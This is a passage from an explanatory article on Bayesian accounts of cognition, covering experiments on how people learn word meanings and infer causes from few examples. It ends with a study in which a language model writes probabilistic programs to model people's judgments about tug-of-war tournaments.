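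Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They varied the timing, the order and grouping of the trials, and whether the single example and the set of three had the same label. They measured the effect in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating narrowing after three examples.

| Which trials came first | Examples side by side | Examples one at a time |
|---|---|---|
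| One example | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three examples | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Of the four factors, only trial order reliably predicted the size of the effect. The reversal appeared only when the sets of three came first and people saw the examples one at a time.

Lewis and Frank offered an explanation consistent with the Bayesian account. Someone who has just seen three Dalmatians may treat the next one as a fourth example rather than a fresh start. With the invented numbers above, the odds for "Dalmatian" would then be 500 to 1, so people should answer narrowly after the "single" example too. Lewis and Frank proposed this after seeing their results, and one result fits it poorly. Using a different word for the later Dalmatian should have signaled a fresh start, but it made no difference.

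The other objects on display may also affect how people interpret a new word. In *Spotting Dalmatians* (2019), Felix Wang and John Trueswell examined how contrasting objects help learners find narrow meanings. People who have already worked through several displays of Dalmatians, poodles and bees may have learned which distinctions the experimenter has in mind.

Caplan (2025) reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data with this possibility in mind in *Word learning as category formation*. In the second half of the critical trials, people answered narrowly regardless of the examples they had seen. This makes the large effects in the top row of the table harder to interpret, because the sets of three always came later in those experiments. Caplan therefore compared only the trials that came first, which meant comparing different people. Three examples still led to much narrower choices than one. Choices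 were also broader when the examples appeared one at a time, but the coefficient for timing was less than a quarter as large as the one for number of examples. Caplan found no sign that either effect depended on the other.

Lewis and Frank were right that people can narrow a word's meaning without seeing examples side by side, and Spencer and colleagues were right that timing affects how people generalize. Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments with children avoided the problem of order, because each child saw only single examples or only sets of three.

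### Two explanations without the size principle

Even a reliable effect does not show that people use the size principle, because other processes could produce the same choices. *Learning Words in Space and Time*, a second paper by Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2021), simulates interacting groups of neurons. One grid of neurons represents where objects are and what they look like, and a second grid links appearances to words.

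Each visible object produces a peak of activity in the first grid. Active neurons excite their closest neighbors and inhibit those slightly further away. Three Dalmatians seen together produce peaks so close that they inhibit each other's edges, which makes all three narrower. The activity they pass to the second grid covers a narrow range of appearances. A poodle falls outside that range, so the simulation does not extend the word to it. A single Dalmatian produces a wider peak, which a poodle can overlap.

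Dalmatians shown one at a time cannot inhibit one another, so each produces a wide peak. Because the dogs also look slightly different, their peaks together cover a slightly wider range than the peak from a single example. The simulation therefore reproduces the reversal. Its average error across the first two experiments by Spencer and colleagues was 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the Bayesian model. On the six-example experiment, which was not used for tuning, the errors were 0.14 and 0.21, respectively.

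Jenkins and colleagues tuned 19 parameters by hand, whereas the Bayesian model had two. Their simulation still did better on standard measures that penalize extra parameters. A more serious problem is that, in Caplan's reanalysis, three examples shown one at a time did narrow a word's meaning, and the simulation's mechanism does not explain why.

Caplan's model stores a word's meaning as a list of weighted features. Features that distinguish dogs from other animals are easy to notice and get high weights, while features peculiar to Dalmatians get low ones. The learner applies the word to a new object unless the total weight of the stored features that the object lacks exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a learner who sees one Dalmatian called a "fep" gives spots a weight of 0.3. The learner will then accept a poodle as a fep, even though it lacks spots. Seeing three Dalmatians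 together raises the weight of spots to 0.9, so the learner no longer accepts the poodle.

When the examples come one at a time, the learner forms a meaning from the first and keeps it as long as later examples fit. Two more Dalmatians increase the learner's confidence but don't change the meaning. In all 1,024 combinations of parameters that Caplan tried, the model's choices narrowed after three side-by-side examples and were broader when the same examples came in sequence. With parameters tuned on three of seven conditions from Spencer and colleagues, the model's average error was about 5 percentage points.

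This model has the same difficulty as the neural simulation. If later examples leave the meaning unchanged, three Dalmatians shown in sequence should have the same effect as one. The features are also placeholders, and Caplan makes the basic-level ones more prominent by assumption, much as Xu and Tenenbaum built in a basic-level bias. Both rival models show that a process can produce the suspicious coincidence effect without calculating probabilities when examples appear together, but they explain less well why the number of examples matters when they appear one at a time.

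### Who chose the examples

The Bayesian account also predicts that examples someone picks without knowing what the word means should not narrow its meaning, because they are weakly sampled. This prediction is harder to derive from visual comparison.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a second paper from 2007, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*, using unfamiliar computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, she named only the first, asked the child to find two more, and offered a sticker for getting both right. The children picked objects that closely resembled the first, and she confirmed that they were feps.

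Both groups ended up with essentially the same three labeled objects. In the invented example, however, only the first object in the sticker condition gives information about the size of the category. It moves the odds in favor of "dog" from 20:1 to 2:1, and the other two objects should not change them further. The results agreed with this reasoning. Adults and preschoolers restricted the word to the narrow group when the experimenter had chosen all three examples, but extended it to the larger basic-level group when they had chosen two of the examples themselves.

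An associative account has trouble with this result because the pairings of words and objects are nearly identical. Spencer and colleagues acknowledged that their own account, based on perceptual and memory processes, did not readily explain it. The result is therefore better evidence for reasoning about samples than the suspicious coincidence effect alone. Lewis and Frank repeated the study in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016) and found a smaller difference in the same direction. This supports the prediction but suggests that the original study overestimated how much learners attend to who chose the examples.

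### Does a theory of learning need mental steps?

The dispute over timing was partly about whether a computational-level theory is enough to explain word learning. The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked such theories in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), complaining that many Bayesian models explain behavior from the structure of the environment and an assumption of rationality, with little attention to mental processes. They compared this to behaviorism, the earlier school of psychology that tried to explain behavior without referring to the mind.

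Jones and Love wanted to keep Bayesian models. In their view, Bayes' rule plays a fairly simple role, and most of a model's psychological content lies in its hypotheses and priors. They wanted researchers to treat these as claims about what is in people's minds, and to test them against theories of memory, attention and learning.

Nick Chater, Tenenbaum and four colleagues replied in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* (2011) that hardly anyone held the view being criticized. They said that Bayesian researchers already studied how the mind represents knowledge and how it might approximate Bayesian calculations. They also argued that explaining why an inference makes sense helps researchers find the process that carries it out.

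Word learning gives some support to each side. The computational analysis led to the sticker experiment, which few people would have thought of while studying visual comparison. But Xu and Tenenbaum's formula multiplies the same factors whether the examples appear together or one at a time, so it predicts no effect of timing. A learner who forgets the first Dalmatian before the third appears would have less evidence of a coincidence, so a model with limited memory might predict the broader choices people make when examples come one at a time.

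## Inferring causes from little evidence

In the number game and in word learning, each hypothesis is a set of things. For causal learning, Tenenbaum and Griffiths used causal graphs as hypotheses. These are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and each arrow has a probability. Bayes' rule applies to these graphs in the same way as it does to sets.

*Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) begins with James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon who poured cold water over seven patients with a contagious fever. All seven recovered, and he went on to treat hundreds more. Currie had to judge both whether the water had any effect and how strong that effect was. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that the leading theories of causal learning addressed only the strength of an effect, although people are often trying to work out whether a causal link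 exists.

### Whether a cause works, and how well

The simplest measure of a cause's strength is ΔP ("delta P"), the effect's rate with the cause minus its rate without it:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng objected that ΔP measures correlation, not causation. She proposed causal power instead:

causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

Suppose researchers inject 60 mice with a chemical to see whether it switches on a gene, and leave another 60 alone. They find the gene active in 36 of the injected mice and 30 of the others. In a second study, with a different chemical and gene, the numbers are 60 and 54. ΔP is 0.1 in both studies. Without the chemical, though, the gene would have been inactive in about 30 of the injected mice in the first study and only about six in the second. The first chemical switched it on in about six of those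 30 mice, and the second did so in all six, so causal power is 0.2 in the first study and 1 in the second.

Both measures assume the link exists and estimate its strength. They also don't depend on the number of observations, so an effect in 2 of 4 treated mice and none of 4 untreated mice gives the same values as an effect in 25 of 50 treated mice and none of 50 untreated mice.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own measure, causal support, compares a graph that has the link with one that lacks it:

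causal support = log [P(data | graph with the link) / P(data | graph without it)]

Positive values favor a link and negative values count against it. Without a link, only background causes can produce the effect. With one, the candidate cause can also produce it, independently of the background, so the effect is absent only when both fail to produce it. The learner doesn't know the strength of either, so the calculation averages over all strengths from 0 to 1, treating them as equally probable beforehand.

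Suppose a single patient receives a new treatment and recovers. If only background causes can produce recovery, its average probability is 1/2. If the treatment can also cause recovery, the average probability that both causes fail is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the average probability of recovery is 3/4. The recovery is therefore 1.5 times as probable if the treatment can cause it as if it can't, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. ΔP and causal power are undefined here because there are no untreated patients.

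Now suppose eight mice get an injection, eight do not, and the gene is inactive in all sixteen. The background causes are equally likely to fail under both graphs, but under the graph with the link, the chemical must also have failed eight times. Averaged over all possible strengths of the link, the probability of those eight failures is 1/9, so support is log(1/9), or −2.2. If the gene is active in all sixteen mice, it is active even without the injection, so any effect of the chemical would be hidden. Support is then +0.3, slightly above zero because sixteen successes are a little more probable with two possible causes than with one.

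The table gives the values that the formulas produce for these cases and three in between.

| Gene active, injected mice | Gene active, other mice | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | undefined | +0.3 |
| 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |

Marc Buehner and Cheng had already tested people on these five combinations and ten others, showing them one case at a time. When ΔP was zero, people's ratings of the cause fell as the effect became rarer. Psychologists called this pattern the "frequency illusion", but causal support predicts it, so it may not be an illusion. Across all fifteen combinations, causal support had a correlation of .968 with the average ratings, compared with .889 for ΔP and .881 for causal power.

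Other data separate the measures less clearly. In a survey of 108 Stanford students, Griffiths and Tenenbaum rescaled each measure to fit the students' ratings as well as possible. The correlations were .952 for support, .943 for ΔP and .660 for causal power, but an ordinary chi-squared test of independence did slightly better than all three, at .965.

Predictions about sample size provide a sharper test. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank imaginary mouse studies by how likely it was that an injected chemical activated a gene. When the gene was active in half of the injected mice and none of the others, 17 people ranked larger studies higher. When it was active in no mice, 16 ranked larger studies lower. Support predicts both orders, while ΔP and causal power predict neither.

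People can also judge the strength of a cause. When researchers asked how likely a mouse without the active gene was to acquire it after an injection, the answers came closer to causal power, which is the quantity they had asked about. So no single measure should fit every causal judgment.

### Few causes and strong ones

Treating all causal strengths as equally probable is itself an assumption about the world. *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2008) replaced it with a prior that favors a few strong causes. Learners who expect strong causes can reach conclusions quickly when causes are in fact strong, because a strong cause takes few observations to detect.

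Lu, Cheng and their colleagues wanted one model for both kinds of judgment. They reported that when people decide whether a link exists, they give more weight than causal support predicts to causal power and to how common the effect is without the cause, and less weight to sample size. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had themselves mentioned a consistent result, an earlier experiment that found no significant effect of total sample size on people's ratings. They used rankings partly because they expected these to be more sensitive.

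The two models use the same graphs and both assume that causes act independently, so the difference between them is in their priors. This difference shows why the criticism that researchers can adjust priors to fit their data matters, and how researchers can answer it. Lu and colleagues tested their prior on several datasets, covering judgments of how strong a causal link is and whether one exists, which is harder than choosing a prior to fit one experiment.

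### The blicket detector

The mouse studies provide dozens of observations, but small children often learn a cause from two or three. To study this, Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and others used a "blicket detector", a box that seems to light up and play music when certain objects, called blickets, touch it. An experimenter secretly controls the box.

Suppose objects A and B light up the box together, and then A lights it up alone. A is now certainly a blicket, and B seems less likely to be one than before, even though B has not been tested again. Psychologists call this backward blocking. It is a problem for the simplest associative theories, in which a learner adjusts the link between an object and an outcome only when the object is present.

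For a Bayesian learner, the answer depends on how common blickets are. Let ρ be the proportion of objects that are blickets. When A and B light up the box together, at least one of them must be a blicket, and the probability that each is a blicket rises from ρ to 1/(2 − ρ). When A then lights up the box alone, A is enough to explain the earlier result, so the probability that B is a blicket returns to ρ.

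| Proportion of blickets | B at the start | B after A and B work together | B after A works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, in *Bayes and blickets* (2011), tested this on 60 college students. The detector was a disguised coffee maker that supposedly scanned pencils for "super lead". Each student first saw 12 pencils tested, of which 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 contained super lead, depending on the group. They then took two new pencils from the same cup, saw the pair set off the detector together, saw one set it off alone, and rated each pencil at every stage.

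All 60 participants gave the pencil that worked alone the highest possible rating. Ratings of its partner rose most where super pencils were rare, then fell back to about their starting level, or slightly below it in the group where half the pencils were super. The model's predictions correlated at .97 with the 30 average ratings, without any parameters fitted to those ratings. The correlation for causal power was .325, although causal power was not designed to use information about how common causes are.

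Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik found a similar pattern in children in 2004. They showed children that either 2 or 10 of 12 blocks were blickets, then ran the backward-blocking sequence with two new blocks. Four-year-olds usually said the second block was a blicket when blickets were common, but not when they were rare. Three-year-olds did not seem to take into account how common blickets were.

A much simpler strategy would give the same answers. A person could deduce that A is a blicket, realize that this leaves B undecided, and guess about B from how common blickets are. Griffiths and colleagues therefore designed a sequence that tested objects only in pairs: A and B light up the box, then A and C do. Deduction can't determine whether any particular object is a blicket, but a Bayesian learner who thinks blickets are rare should suspect A, because a single blicket would explain both events.

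Twenty adults who had seen that only 2 of 12 pencils were super rated how likely new pencils were to be super, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 2.5 at the start, when the model's probability was 0.17. After the first event, they gave A and B 4.6 (model 0.55). After the second, they gave A 6.7 (model 0.88), and B and C 3.4 (model 0.27). People's ratings moved in the directions the model predicted, but not as far.

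Sixteen four-year-olds saw the same sequence with blocks. They called A a blicket 87 percent of the time, B 63 percent and C 50 percent. When two new blocks, X and Y, then lit up the box together, the children called each a blicket 87 percent of the time. The model correctly predicts that B and C rank below X and Y. It also predicts that A ranks well above X and Y, but the children called all three blickets equally often.

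Later versions of associative learning theory can explain backward blocking, because they let the link between an object and an outcome weaken while the object is absent. The effect of rarity is harder for them to explain, because every group of students saw the same events in the test. But Griffiths and colleagues suggested that, because the pencils all looked alike, a new pencil might inherit some of the association that earlier ones had built up. They suspected that some extended associative model could fit their results, but left open whether it would be as simple as their own model.

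### How a theory generates the graphs

The Bayesian model of the blicket detector learns quickly because it considers so few possibilities. In *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that these possibilities come from people's intuitive theories, their everyday knowledge of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they can affect one another. Such a theory has three parts.

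One part of the theory lists the kinds of things and their properties, here objects, detectors and the property of being a blicket. Another specifies which links are plausible. Putting an object on the detector can make it light up, but the light cannot make someone put an object on the detector. The third part defines the form of the links. The detector lights up if, and only if, at least one blicket is on it. The theory generates four graphs for two objects, A and B, with arrows to the light from neither object, only A, only B, or both. It generates eight graphs for three objects.

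Children have theories of this kind about real devices. In experiments from 1982, Thomas Shultz found that they expected a lamp rather than a fan to make a spot of light, a fan rather than a tuning fork to blow out a candle, and a tuning fork rather than a lamp to make a box resonate.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum used this idea to explain why some causes take much longer to learn than others. A person who knows little about a chemical and a gene may need dozens of observations to learn whether one affects the other. With the blicket detector, people need only a handful because they know that a blicket always activates it. When one ball hits another and the second moves off, a single collision is enough because people have detailed expectations about how objects move. Psychologists had previously usually explained these kinds of learning as separate abilities.

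A strong theory helps only if it is roughly right. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that a learner with a wrong theory can reason correctly and still hold false beliefs after extensive experience. Their framework also does not explain how people acquire a theory. The researchers wrote the blicket theory themselves, and in the pencil experiment they told participants its most important rule.

### Learning the theory as well as the causes

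Hierarchical Bayesian models can learn such a theory from data. Suppose a learner doesn't know whether a detector is perfect, always responding to blickets and never to anything else, or faulty, making a mistake 10 percent of the time. The model applies Bayes' rule at two levels. The hypotheses at the upper level are these two theories, and those at the lower level are the graphs that show which objects are blickets.

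If the learner tests six objects three times each, and five always work while one never does, the odds in favor of a perfect detector rise from even to about 6.6 to 1. This assumes the learner already expects five-sixths of objects to be blickets. If any object works once and fails once, the probability of a perfect detector falls to zero.

The theory then changes what the learner concludes about new objects. Suppose A activates the detector alone, B fails to activate it alone, and the two together activate it twice. B cannot be a blicket if the detector is perfect, but if the detector is faulty, it may have missed B, and the probability that B is a blicket is still about 0.40.

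Griffiths and colleagues ran this experiment with 24 adults. Those trained on a reliable pencil scanner rated B at 0.6 out of 10, while those trained on an unreliable one rated B at 3.75. The adults had learned a general fact about the machine from six pencils and applied it to new pencils. Both groups saw the same test events, so how often those events occurred together cannot by itself explain the difference.

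The same experiment with 24 four-year-olds had a more puzzling result. After training on the reliable machine, the children called B a blicket 8 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent after the unreliable one. In another test on the unreliable machine, B failed once and was never on the machine when it lit up. The model gives B nearly the same probability of being a blicket in this test, 0.36, as in the first test on that machine, but the children said yes only 21 percent of the time. In the first test B had been present during two successes, which suggests that simple association influenced the children's answers. Association alone would not explain why children trained on the reliable machine ignored those two successes.

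Children can also learn more unusual rules. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes experiments in which participants had to work out whether a machine needed a single block or a combination to make it go. Children and adults both thought at first that combinations were less likely. After seeing evidence that the machine needed one, children applied the rule to new blocks substantially more often than adults did. A hierarchical model can explain this if adults hold their initial theory more firmly and so need more evidence to give it up. But in all these experiments the learner chooses between a few rules that the researchers have in mind, so the models don't explain how people think of new rules.

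### Hypotheses written as programs

A graph with fixed variables is also too limited for much everyday reasoning. In a tug-of-war tournament, for example, any number of athletes may compete, and the teams may change between matches. A short probabilistic program can describe all such tournaments. It draws each athlete's strength at random once and their effort at random for each match. It then multiplies the two to find how hard the athlete pulls, adds up the pulls on each team, and picks the team with the larger total as the winner.

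To infer causes from results, a computer can run the program many times and keep only the runs that match what happened. If Kay has beaten every opponent but lost one match, then in most of the remaining runs Kay is strong and lost that match through low effort. This is ordinary Bayesian inference in which the program defines the hypotheses and their priors.

For years, researchers wrote each program by hand, and it could handle only the factors they had thought of. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had a language model write a new program for each situation. The language model translates a description of the situation into code, adds relevant background knowledge, lists what depends on what, and then writes the full program. A separate procedure does the probabilistic inference. Tenenbaum, one of the senior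 authors, recommends the same division of labor in his 2026 *Dædalus* essay.

The most demanding of their three experiments used nine descriptions of tug-of-war and canoe-racing tournaments. Twenty people first added comments that would change their own predictions, such as that an athlete had just taken an energy drink or had pulled a shoulder muscle. Another 20 people read the results with these comments and, for each tournament, answered three questions about athletes' strength, three about their effort in particular matches, and two about future matches. They gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were.

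The system wrote ten programs for each tournament, to represent ten people, and drew 500 samples from each program. One program multiplied an athlete's pull by 1.3 after an energy drink, and another multiplied it by 0.7 after a shoulder injury. The system's answers were substantially closer to people's than the same language model's answers were when it worked alone, whether the model answered directly or reasoned in words first. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model alone, unlike people, sometimes let one surprising loss outweigh all the other results.

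An easier experiment with 78 participants included a third sport, biathlon, for which programs brought little or no advantage. People's answers also varied so much that the comparisons are imprecise. The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is far behind current systems, and Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to do better both alone and when writing programs. Their results therefore can't show that a current language model would need the programs to match people's judgments.

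The system also had help with the hardest part, because its prompts included complete programs for other sports, and it often recombined their pieces instead of inventing new ones. It could not reliably represent the fact that an injury affects only later matches until the researchers gave it code for reasoning about the order of events. The rest of its background knowledge came from a language model trained on far more words than any child hears. The system therefore suggests how an adult might use existing knowledge in a new situation, but not how a child acquires that knowledge from a few examples.
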